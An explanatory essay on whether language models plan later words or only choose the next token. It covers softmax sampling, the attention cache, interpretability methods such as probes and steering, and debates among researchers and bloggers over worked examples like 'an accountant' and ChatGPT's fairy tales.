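# Do language models plan ahead, or only choose the next word?

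## How a language model writes, and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants and coding tools run on such models, and they can turn a short request into a story, a rhymed poem or a working program that holds together over many pages. The model writes this text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Human writers usually have some idea of where a passage is going before they begin it, and researchers disagree about whether anything comparable happens inside a language model. Some think a model only ever picks a likely next token. Others think it settles the larger features of a text before the details. A third group finds that models plan only a short way ahead, and only on particular tasks.

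Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave language models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". A natural continuation is "an accountant". The model has to write "an" first, but "an" is correct only because of the noun that comes after it. Finding out whether that noun influenced the choice of "an" requires some knowledge of how models run and what researchers can measure inside them.

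### The generation loop

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2-small, a 2019 model that still serves as a reference, has 50,257 of them, as Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics …*, sets out. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

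p(token j) = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_j is the score of token j, and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. The probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose that "an" scores 2, "a" scores 1, and every other token scores too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "an" is 73%. At 0.5, the probability is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Once the program has drawn a token, the model cannot delete it and must continue from there.

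Writing in this way does not by itself rule out texts that look planned. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point to the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) × …

A good enough next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts whose human authors planned every line. The probability of "an" also depends on the words that could come after it, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all *continuations* (stretches of text that could follow) that begin with "an". A perfect predictor would have to get that sum right. The chain rule does not determine how a real model computes its probabilities, or whether that computation involves any representation of "accountant".

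### Layers, hidden states and the attention cache

The model computes the scores from the text using a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2-small. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2-small) that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then updates each vector by adding another vector to it. The vector at one token position in one layer is called a *hidden state*.

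A layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information between positions. At each position, it computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, then uses them to add a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The second, a feed-forward network (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token scores from the hidden state at the final position alone.

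Each position in the text can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because a mask sets the weight it gives to later positions to exactly zero. The other operations in a layer don't mix positions. Pakniyat uses these two facts to prove that adding a token leaves every hidden state at the earlier positions unchanged, as long as the text still fits within the model's maximum length. The program can therefore store the vectors that attention needs from earlier positions, called keys and values, in an *attention cache* instead of processing the whole text again for each new token. Pakniyat also proves that running the model on the newest token with the cache gives exactly the same next-token scores as running it on the full text.

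Apart from the text, the cache is the only memory a model has while it writes. The text completely determines the cache, so erasing it and running the model over the same text reproduces the same numbers. This is one reason people dispute whether a plan that the model could rebuild at every token is really a plan. The model also cannot revise what it has stored. If a hidden state at "is" encodes "accountant" and the text then continues differently, that hidden state stays the same, and later positions can only give it less weight.

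The architecture also restricts which results a model can pass on. Attention in layer 8 reads what layer 7 produced at its own position and at earlier ones. Information can therefore move to later positions and higher layers, but it returns to lower layers only through the token that the program has just drawn. Later positions can read information that first appears in layer 10's output only from layer 11 upwards. They cannot read the top layer's output, which is used only to compute the next-token distribution. So if a model has selected "accountant" by the time it reaches "is", later positions can read this from the cache only if the information is already present below the top layer.

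### Training on the next token

A language model gets most of its ability from training on a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to raise the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the token that actually comes next at each point in the text.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, never from its own output. This is called *teacher forcing*. Take the training sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". After "is", the training procedure compares the model's distribution with the true next token, "an", and adjusts the parameters to make "an" more probable. It then supplies "an" as input for the next prediction, even if the model had put nearly all its probability on "a". When the model generates text, its input includes the tokens it has already written. Bachmann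 and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing these two situations because a model can fail in either one for different reasons. It may never have learned to predict well, or it may have learned to predict well but go wrong during generation by building on its own mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls the mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias".

Pretraining rewards a language model at each position for the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. It doesn't directly reward planning, so any tendency to prepare for later tokens has to arise as a by-product. Many current models also go through later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which they learn from text they generated themselves.

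### Four tools

A *probe* is a small model, often just one matrix of weights, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a language model's hidden states without changing the language model. To look for "accountant" at the word "is", a researcher could collect the hidden states at "is" from many similar sentences, label each with the noun that came next, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the hidden states carry information about the noun.

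*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run, and measures how the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a well-known case in which a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave "Seattle" much probability. They then restored the original hidden states one at a time to find which of them brought the answer back. A related method, ablation, sets all or part of a hidden state to zero or to an average value and checks whether the model performs worse.

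*Steering* adds a chosen vector to a hidden state to push the model towards some output. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) build a vector for a pair of answers, such as "heart" and "eye". They average the hidden states at a chosen position, such as the question mark, over questions that suggest "eye", then subtract the average over questions that suggest "heart". They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at that single position while the model is answering a "heart" question. In an ordinary run the text determines the cache. Steering changes the cache without changing the words of the question, so any change in the later text must come from the altered hidden state.

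The fourth tool looks for *features*, which are directions or units inside a model that are active for one recognisable concept. Individual neurons seemed poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers can instead look for features among the units of a *transcoder*, a separate network trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's feed-forward networks from the same input. A transcoder has many more units than the network it reproduces, but only a few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in 2024 to trace computations in language models. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose scores it raises. They can then switch the feature off or turn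 it up, and follow its influence on other features.

Transcoders imitate the real model imperfectly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer model with a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. On a test set of varied prompts, the substitute and the original agreed on the most likely next token half the time. To analyse a single prompt, they added corrections that made the outputs match exactly. Matching outputs can still come from different internal steps, so they checked their findings by perturbing the original model, which mostly responded as expected from the traced features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows in a toy model with known workings that such a transcoder can present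 a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps.

The case against studying individual neurons has also weakened. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Most published work on planning, however, uses transcoders or whole hidden states.

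### Reading information and changing it

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from its hidden states, even though the task requires no planning.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models on nested brackets, such as ([{}]), and found a gap between what probes could read from the models and what the models relied on. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read from the hidden states how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart they were. Yet on the harder versions of the task, removing the direction that encoded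 depth did not lower accuracy. Blocking only the attention link back to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. Further interventions suggested that depth and distance do help to direct the attention, but probe accuracy did not indicate which part mattered most. These models had only two layers, and the task depends on retrieving one item, which may exaggerate the gap.

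The gap exists in large models too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a probe that reads whether a language model treats a statement as true, and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answers, so a probe's failure to find something is only weak evidence that it is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, patching some hidden states changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

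Zhang and colleagues rank interventions well above probes as evidence of cause, but warn that they may introduce artefacts. For example, steering a model strongly enough towards "accountant" might make it produce the word even if it normally does so by another route. Steering therefore shows that a hidden state *can* control later text, but not that it does so in normal use. To test that, researchers also need to remove the representation and see what the model can no longer do.

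### What could happen before "an"

With these tools in hand, the competing accounts of "an accountant" become specific enough to test.

On the first account, the model makes a *flat choice*, picking the next token without an earlier, larger decision about the text to guide it. After "is", the most likely tokens include "a" and "an", with probabilities that reflect patterns in the preceding words. The noun then depends on which article the program draws. If it draws "an", "accountant" becomes likely, partly because "an" rules out "bookkeeper". If it draws "a", "bookkeeper" becomes the better continuation.

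*Progressive determination* means that a text takes shape in stages, with larger features such as its kind, topic and structure narrowing the choice of smaller ones. Here the model would first determine that the sentence defines an occupation in finance, and would choose the exact words last. It could write "an" before settling on "accountant", as long as the broader choices came earlier and constrained the narrower ones.

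Hanna and Ameisen define planning in terms of a particular later word or concept, and their definition has two parts. In *forward planning*, the model has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to produce that word. In the example, a representation of "accountant" at "is" would cause the model to write "accountant" two tokens later. In *backward planning*, the model uses the same representation to choose the words in between, so that the later word fits. The representation of "accountant" would then be partly why the model writes "an" rather than "a".

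A model's representation of a later word can lead it to write that word without shaping the words in between. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably did not shape the words in between. Maar and colleagues define forward planning a little differently, as the creation of a representation that encodes properties of a later word. They call the planning "successful" if the representation also has a causal effect. Under their definition, a probe could be enough to suggest forward planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires an intervention.

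A finished sentence doesn't show which account is right, because a model could produce "an accountant" either by planning the noun first or by choosing "an" and then a noun that fits it. To test this, researchers can suppress the model's representation of "accountant" at the word "is". If the model was planning backward from "accountant", "an" should become less probable. Researchers have now tried this test on models of several sizes.

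## The case that a model only ever chooses the next token

In the livestreamed talk *What is ChatGPT doing...and why does it work?* (2023), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram said that ChatGPT writes an essay one word at a time, working out only what to put down next given what it has already written. He said "it doesn't have a global plan about what's going to happen". Benzon (2023) disputed this in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, because ChatGPT's stories follow such a regular course that there seemed to be a loose plan behind them.

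Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023) describes ChatGPT as producing an essay by repeatedly answering the question "given the text so far, what should the next word be?" A table of word counts could not supply the answer, because English has about 40,000 common words, which make 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples, too many to count reliably in existing text. ChatGPT instead uses a network that has picked up regularities in language, including the nested structure of sentences, and that matches texts by meaning more than by exact wording. For each token, numbers pass through the network's layers once, with no looping back.

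A model could use very sophisticated statistics and still only ever choose the next token. People who think models work this way can accept that the grammar, topic and style of the earlier text all affect the next-token distribution. They deny only that any larger decision about the rest of the text, or any representation of a word still to come, guides the model's choice of the next token.

### No memory beyond the text

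In the comments under Benzon's post, a user called tgb defended Wolfram. Benzon had compared ChatGPT to a jazz musician improvising a solo, but tgb replied that the musician has thoughts separate from the notes played so far, while a language model has only the tokens so far. If the model forms a plan at "Once upon a time", it has to form one again from scratch after the next token, and the new plan could be very different even if the model had predicted that token. To tgb, this was not much like a human author's plan for a story.

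tgb also proposed a test case. Suppose a person writes the first half of a story in ChatGPT's usual manner and asks ChatGPT to finish it. The second half will probably have the usual structure too. ChatGPT can't have planned the story at its first word, because someone else wrote the opening. Benzon answered that ChatGPT had at least read the first half, and could continue it according to a plan of its own. Both points seem right. A well-formed story is poor evidence of a plan made at the start, but the model could still form a plan when it takes over in the middle.

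The weak part of the no-memory argument is the phrase "from scratch". Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that adding "time" to "Once upon a" doesn't change the values the model has already computed. If the hidden states at "a" contain a plan, that plan is still in the attention cache when the model chooses the word after "time". The model may depart from the plan because of what it computes at the new position, but the stored plan doesn't change. Benzon soon settled on a similar description, writing that ChatGPT does predict one token at a time, but that each prediction in effect involves "reassembling" the plan.

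A model still differs from a human author in that the same text always gives it the same plan, if it has one, because the text determines its hidden states. A person can write "Once upon a time" with a dragon in mind one day and a wedding in mind the next. For a model, chance enters only when the program draws a token, so the model can't choose the dragon at random and keep that choice out of the text. This is why some researchers ask models to think of a number and not reveal it.

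A commenter named Max Loh proposed a thought experiment in which you show a person a block of text and ask for the next word. You then rewind the person's brain to the moment before the question, add the word to the text, and ask again. The person never remembers choosing any of the earlier words, so they can't be carrying a plan from one word to the next. Yet if they choose carefully each time, the text will still make sense. Loh concluded that it doesn't matter whether a model has a global plan, as long as it writes like someone who has one.

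The rewound person can still plan within each step. When they read "Someone who handles financial records is", they might think of "accountant", choose "an" to fit it, and then forget both. When they read the sentence again with "an" added, they would probably think of "accountant" again. So a later word can influence an earlier one even if the person forgets everything between words. A model also keeps more than this person does, because its cache preserves its intermediate results as well as the words.

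tgb's own comparison with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, leads to the same conclusion. AlphaGo plays just as well from a given position whether or not it made the moves that led there. It needs no lasting plan, and tgb preferred to describe it as only picking the best next move. But AlphaGo picks that move by examining possible future moves, as tgb acknowledged. The two sides here partly disagree about the word "plan". If a plan has to be a commitment that a writer carries privately from one word to the next, a language model has none. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires only that a representation of a later word affects the text, and such a representation could do so even if the model had to rebuild it at every token.

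### Choosing word by word and choosing whole texts

Another commenter thought the chain rule of probability almost fully explained why a model's output seems to take the whole text into account. If the probabilities are exact, sampling a text word by word gives each possible text the same chance as sampling it whole.

Suppose "Someone who handles financial records is" has only three possible endings: "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "an auditor" with 0.1 and "a bookkeeper" with 0.2. A program could draw a whole ending at once, or it could draw the article first and then the noun. "An" begins two of the endings, so its probability is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for "a". Drawing "an" rules out "bookkeeper" and raises the probability of "accountant" to 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

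| Ending | Probability as a whole | Article | Noun, given the article | Article × noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an accountant | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.7 |
| an auditor | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| a bookkeeper | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both procedures produce each ending equally often, so nobody could tell from the finished sentences which one was used. The commenter suggested that this surprises people because they expect conditional probabilities to follow the direction of cause and effect. The 0.8 for "an" already reflects which nouns are likely, even though the article comes first and so seems to determine the noun.

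The equality holds only at a temperature of 1. Wolfram reports that 0.8 seems to work best for essays. A temperature below 1 favors the likelier tokens at each step, without regard to the probability of the whole text. Suppose the probabilities were 0.45 for "a bookkeeper", 0.3 for "an accountant" and 0.25 for "an auditor". At a temperature near zero, the program would write "an", because the endings that begin with it add up to 0.55, and then "accountant", even though "a bookkeeper" is the most likely ending.

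The chain rule supports neither the view that models plan nor the view that they only pick tokens, though people on both sides sometimes cite it. A model could arrive at a probability of 0.8 for "an" in at least two ways. It might represent the three nouns, weight them, and add up the weights of those that take "an". Or it might have learned directly that "an" follows descriptions of this kind about 80% of the time, without representing any noun until it has written the article. Either model would write "an" in 80% of its attempts and follow it with "accountant" in 87.5% of those, so no number of samples from this sentence would distinguish them.

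Suppressing the representation of "accountant" could distinguish a model that chooses the article by adding up the probabilities of nouns from one that learned the article directly. If the first model redistributes the probability of "accountant" proportionally among the remaining nouns, "auditor" and "bookkeeper" keep their ratio of 1 to 2, so the probability of "an" falls from 0.8 to about 0.33. In the model that learned the article directly, it stays at 0.8.

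Real models must also use shortcuts that the chain rule doesn't describe. With the vocabulary of GPT-2-small, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, so no model can find the probability of "an" by going through every continuation. A model could, for example, represent a few likely nouns or associate descriptions directly with articles.

Some critics of next-token prediction base their case on how errors accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan set out the calculation. If a model has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong token at each step, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. This assumes that only one response is correct, which is more realistic for a long multiplication than for a story. Bachmann and Nagarajan also argue that the calculation shows only how a model might fail to *carry out* a plan, and that a program that checks the model's work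 and backtracks after an error might recover the plan.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, based a different argument on computing time. They write that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is a model asked whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, which means that a search for a proof will eventually succeed if the theorem follows, but may never end if it doesn't. No fixed amount of time is enough for every case, yet the model produces its "yes" or "no" after the same number of steps, however hard the question is.

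The work per token grows with the length of the text, because attention has more earlier positions to read. But the number of layers is fixed, and so is the number of sequential steps the model can take before producing a token. Wolfram found that a small transformer trained on sequences of brackets closed short sequences correctly but began to fail on longer ones. He attributed this to the network being "too computationally shallow" to count reliably.

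Kambhampati and colleagues backed their argument with tests in which models had to list actions that would reach a goal. In one domain, Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 problems and GPT-4 solved 35%. The researchers then disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Claude 3 Opus solved none of the 600 disguised problems, and GPT-4 solved one. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were retrieving plans approximately instead of working them out. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The tests also measured planning as problem-solving, which is more demanding than having a noun in mind before writing its article.

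Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, note that language models still form every token with a single pass through the network, even though some tokens are much harder than others. They trained models to pause at selected positions and feed their hidden states back in for several extra steps, training each step to predict one of the tokens ahead. These models did substantially better than ordinary ones on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task. The extra steps evidently helped on tasks that require foresight, but the result doesn't show how far ahead an ordinary model looks in a single pass.

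The usual reply to the constant-time argument is that a model doesn't have to do all its work at one token. Results from earlier positions remain in the cache, so a model can begin working on a problem while it reads the question. This allows more total computation but not a longer chain of steps, because cached results can only feed into higher layers. Writing lengthens the chain because each new token enters at the bottom of the network and starts another pass, in what Wolfram calls an "outer loop". GPT-3 has 96 blocks of layers, so an answer given in one token can draw on at most 96 blocks in sequence. After 1,000 written tokens, the chain can be up to about 96,000 blocks long.

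Each pass hands little information to the next. One token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most about 16 bits, so a long calculation has to leave its intermediate results in the text. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) summarises earlier theoretical work finding that transformers have limited expressive power and that enough written intermediate steps expand it. The summary also includes a result that, for some problems, computing the correct next token takes more than polynomial time. Written reasoning of manageable length would not be enough for those problems.

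Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the reply that a model can reason step by step, and answered that asking it to do so changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That answer is fair if the question is what a model can do in a single token, but it is weaker for stories and programs, where the model writes at length anyway. The constant-time argument rules out unlimited search before each token, but it is compatible with looking a few words ahead, since a fixed number of layers may be enough to get from "handles financial records" to "accountant" and from there to "an".

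### The training objective and the mechanism

Many people object that "just a next-token predictor" describes how developers train a model but explains little about what the trained model does. Nabeel Q, a commenter whom Benzon quotes, wrote that critics who reduce a model to its training objective might as well tell people who are joking or writing plays that they are only optimising for survival and reproduction.

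The first misconception in Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is that a model is "just autocomplete". Lin grants that developers train base models to predict the next token, and that every call to a deployed model still consists of next-token prediction. But Lin considers this account incomplete, because a product may also give the model tools and external memory, and feed the results of its actions back into the next prompt, so that the whole system can act as a decision-making controller. This is a good reason not to judge a product by its model's training objective, but it mostly concerns what surrounds the model. Someone who doubts that models plan could accept all of it, because a model inside such a loop might still choose each token without planning later ones.

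The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that calling a model just a next-token predictor "confuses levels of optimization". Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Training likewise shaped models to predict tokens, but the computations it produced need not resemble a guess at what usually comes next. Alexander's example is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and it compares this count with others by rotating the curve.

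The line break is itself the next token, and Claude can predict it without having decided anything about the rest of the page. The example is therefore compatible with the view that a model only ever chooses the next token. It shows that Claude does something more elaborate than looking up which token tends to follow which, but Wolfram did not claim that models use such crude statistics.

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares two chess programs. One has learned from a database of games to predict the move a grandmaster would make. The other has explored every possible game and plays whichever move gives it the best chance of winning. Both output one move at a time, yet it would be odd to call the second a "next-move predictor". McGoldrick applies this to models that have gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for the outcome of whole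 responses they wrote themselves. On this argument, generating one token at a time is only the form in which a model produces its output.

A chess program that has stored the best move for every position can win without looking ahead, because the search took place before the game. A trained language model could be similar. It might have learned from millions of sentences which articles and sentence openings tend to work out well, and write them without representing what comes next. It might instead have learned to work out the later words afresh each time, or it might use each method in different sentences.

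## The case that text is settled from the whole to the parts

A model that has learned which openings tend to work out well still has to get from the opening to an ending. In *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word*, Benzon argued that ChatGPT manages this because it settles the overall course of a story before the details. ChatGPT often begins its stories with "Once upon a time", but not always, so the phrase can't be what sets a story going. Benzon thought that ChatGPT has already started on a certain kind of story, which makes the phrase likely. Benzon compared ChatGPT to a jazz musician, who knows how many choruses a solo has to fill without knowing its next notes.

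### Stories on three levels

The stories that Benzon studied most closely were 200 or 300 words long. They had three levels: the whole story, its segments (one per paragraph), and the sentences in each segment. The typical story had five segments, which Benzon named Donné (a critics' term for the opening situation), Disturb, Plan, Execute and Celebrate.

One of them, which ChatGPT wrote when Benzon asked for a story about a hero, has five paragraphs of three sentences each. The first sentence introduces a young princess named Aurora in a faraway land, and Benzon calls it entirely formulaic. The second describes Aurora's kindness, and the third gives her golden hair, blue eyes and a beautiful singing voice. Benzon argues that these sentences draw on one population of tokens, those useful for describing Aurora, and that a story which never left this population would not develop. The fourth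 sentence begins "One day, a terrible dragon came to the kingdom", and its tokens come from a new population. In the fifth, no knight or soldier can defeat the dragon, and in the sixth, the people live in fear.

The third paragraph is about what Aurora will do. She is not afraid (sentence seven), she sets out to find the dragon (eight), and she travels for days through the snow to its lair (nine). In the fourth paragraph, she sings, the dragon begins to calm down, and she keeps singing until it is completely calm. In the last paragraph, she comes home a hero, the people cheer, and she lives happily ever after.

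Of the 14 moves from one sentence to the next, ten stay within a segment and four cross into a new one. Benzon treats these as two different kinds of transition. The others are the moves between words within a sentence, from the prompt into the story, and out of the story at the end. ChatGPT predicts the next token in every case, but the range of plausible tokens changes by a different amount for each kind. Benzon wrote, "Those context changes are the 'plan.'"

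Aurora's singing voice, introduced in the third sentence, defeats the dragon in the fourth paragraph. If ChatGPT gave her the voice because she would need it later, it was planning backward from the ending. But it could have written the same story without planning, by giving her a lovely voice because princesses in stories often have one, then using it seven sentences later because she had no other unusual ability in the text so far.

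Benzon also gave ChatGPT finished stories and asked for new versions with one character replaced. When Prince William the Lazy took Aurora's place, the knights dealt with the dragon while William directed them from the castle. When the new hero was called XP-708-DQ, ChatGPT made it a robot and moved the story to a galaxy under attack by aliens. In *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk* (2023), a blog exchange with Victor Mair, Benzon explained these results by conjecturing that ChatGPT draws its tokens from nested probability distributions, one for the whole story, narrower ones for the segments and still narrower ones for the sentences. The new versions show that ChatGPT adjusts many details together, but they are weaker evidence about the order in which it settles them, because the prompt already supplied both the old story and the new hero.

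By then Benzon had collected more than 300 stories. Between 100 and 200 of them came from the prompts "Tell me a story" and "Tell me a story about a hero", and all of those ended happily. A commenter replied that people mostly write fairy tales with happy endings. Benzon accepted this as the ultimate source of the pattern, but wanted to know how ChatGPT keeps to it while writing one token at a time.

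ChatGPT's later training may have made its stories more alike. A commenter on Benzon's earlier post imagined a model that opens 10% of its stories with "Once" and earns high rewards for those stories. Over many updates, reinforcement learning could raise that share to 90%. The first word would then reflect how whole stories had scored during training, even if the model never looked ahead while writing.

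### From a plan at the start to a plan in the weights

Benzon first claimed that the whole course of the story is "in place" when ChatGPT begins. During the discussion, Benzon instead argued that the people who wrote the stories in the training data had plans, and that those plans left a structure that training "smeared" over ChatGPT's 175 billion parameters. In this version of the claim, ChatGPT reassembles that plan at each token.

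The revision addresses the objection that a model has nowhere to keep a plan, but it makes the plan much less specific. The parameters are the same whether ChatGPT is writing about Aurora or giving a recipe for Cornish pasties. They can hold knowledge of how stories usually go, but not a decision about this story. One commenter asked whether a number that ChatGPT had supposedly thought of would be smeared over the parameters too, and Benzon answered that lots of things are. If so, the parameters can't show whether ChatGPT has settled a story's ending. Only the hidden states can, because the model computes them from the particular text it is processing.

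Another commenter in the same discussion suggested thinking of the probabilities of all possible continuations as "a plan with decisions yet to be made". After "Once upon a", the text has a small chance of continuing with "horse" and turning into advice about falling off. If the next word is "time" instead, nearly all the probability moves to fairy tales.

### A hidden variable for the kind of text

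Probability theory can make this description exact. Let z stand for the kind of text, such as a fairy tale or a recipe. It is a *hidden variable*, because the text depends on it but does not state it. The probability of a text is then a sum over kinds:

p(text) = Σ_z p(z) p(text | z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each kind before there is any text, and p(text | z) is the probability of the text among texts of that kind.

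Suppose that a model writes only fairy tales and recipes, and that the two are equally likely. "Once" is the first word with probability 0.6 in a fairy tale and 0.05 in a recipe ("Once the butter has melted"). After the program draws "Once", Bayes' rule gives:

p(fairy tale | "Once") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.3 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92

The next-token distribution mixes fairy tales and recipes in these new proportions. If "upon" follows "Once" with probability 0.9 in fairy tales and 0.02 in recipes, its overall probability is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.02, or about 0.83. Sampling "upon" raises the probability of a fairy tale from 0.92 to 0.998.

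A second variable, s, can stand for the stage of the plot. By the end of Aurora's third sentence, the kind of text is clear, but the stage is still uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the disturbance comes next and a 40% chance of more description. "One", as in "One day", opens the next sentence with probability 0.7 if the disturbance comes next and 0.02 if the description continues. Its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.428. Once the program has drawn "One", the probability that the disturbance has begun is 0.42 / 0.428, or about 0.98. The kind of threat is still undecided, since a witch or a giant could follow "One day" as easily as a dragon.

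If a text takes shape from the whole to the parts, such probabilities should approach 0 or 1 first for the kind of text and last for the exact words. The kind of text should become nearly certain within a few words and stay that way, while the stage should become uncertain again at each segment boundary and then settle quickly. A researcher could estimate these probabilities by stopping a story at many points and having the model finish it 100 times from each. After "Once upon a time", perhaps 99 of the 100 continuations would be fairy tales and 95 would end happily, but only 30 would have a dragon. If the dragon were certain while the kind of story was still in doubt, that would be evidence against the view.

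In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) build a general theory on mixtures of this kind. They imagine cutting off the last part of a story about a cat and having the model write it again. If the cut is short, the remaining text still mentions the cat, so the new ending will probably be about a cat too. If the cut removes the first mention of the cat, the new story may be about a dog.

Their main theorem states when the new story will be a fair draw from some larger group, such as all stories about pets. The text left after the cut must have almost the same distribution for cat stories as for pet stories in general, and almost completely different distributions for pet stories and all other texts. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under two distributions. If the first distance is at most ε and the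 second is at least 1 − ε², then the distribution of new stories is within ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2) of the distribution of pet stories, where W is the total weight of the other texts divided by that of the pet stories. With ε = 0.1 and equal weights, this distance is at most about 0.17. Applying the theorem at several levels gives a tree, in which a text passes from large groups to smaller ones as it grows.

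The theorem is about the distribution of texts, whatever the model computes internally, and doesn't require larger features to come first. To test it, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fill five blanks with one of two words each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja" and "Dog" or "Cat". Over 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the model had written each answer. The first blank was therefore at the top of the tree, even though it was no larger a feature of the text than the fifth. Any text that grows from left to right narrows in this way. Benzon's view also requires that early words settle large features and later words settle small ones.

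Text seems likely to be settled from the whole to the parts in fairy tales, where the first few words reveal the genre, but less so in mathematics. Li and colleagues cut solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark at successive points and had the model finish each one 100 times. In 42% of Llama's solutions, the probability of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points between one cut and the next. The same happened in 30% of solutions for Phi-3 and 17% for Qwen-2.5, two other small models. The final answer, though a large feature of a solution, could therefore depend on one short stretch of the working.

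### Finishing someone else's story

The hidden-variable formula supports tgb's objection about half-written stories. In the formula, the probability that a text is a fairy tale depends on the words so far and not on who wrote them, so a model should continue a person's fairy tale just as it would its own.

Another commenter under Benzon's post took the objection further, arguing that human authors often write in a state of flow, with very little idea of the next sentence, and still produce stories with a beginning, a middle and an end. They can tell which stage they have reached from what is already on the page. If it is blank, they are at the beginning, and if it has a beginning, they are in the middle. The ending often needs some fudging, and the commenter had noticed that GPT fudges its endings a lot. A model that worked like this would have to recognise the current stage and have learned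 what usually comes next, but it wouldn't need any representation of the ending.

Any plan in a model's hidden states also comes from the text, so the objection goes too far if it treats "from the text" and "from a plan" as alternatives. The question is whether the text affects the next word through an internal representation of the kind of story, its stage or its ending. The formula can't settle this, because anyone can sort a model's possible texts into fairy tales and recipes even if nothing inside the model corresponds to z. A researcher would have to keep the half-written story fixed and change the hidden states. If removing a representation of the happy ending made the model leave out details that prepare for it, such as Aurora's voice, the model would be doing more than recognising the current stage.

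### How far ahead people plan

Maar and colleagues point out that people plan their words ahead, and suggest that language models could plausibly have similar mechanisms. Psychologists who study speech distinguish planning the message (what to say) from planning the wording. Speakers usually plan the wording a phrase or less at a time. It is less certain how far ahead they plan the message.

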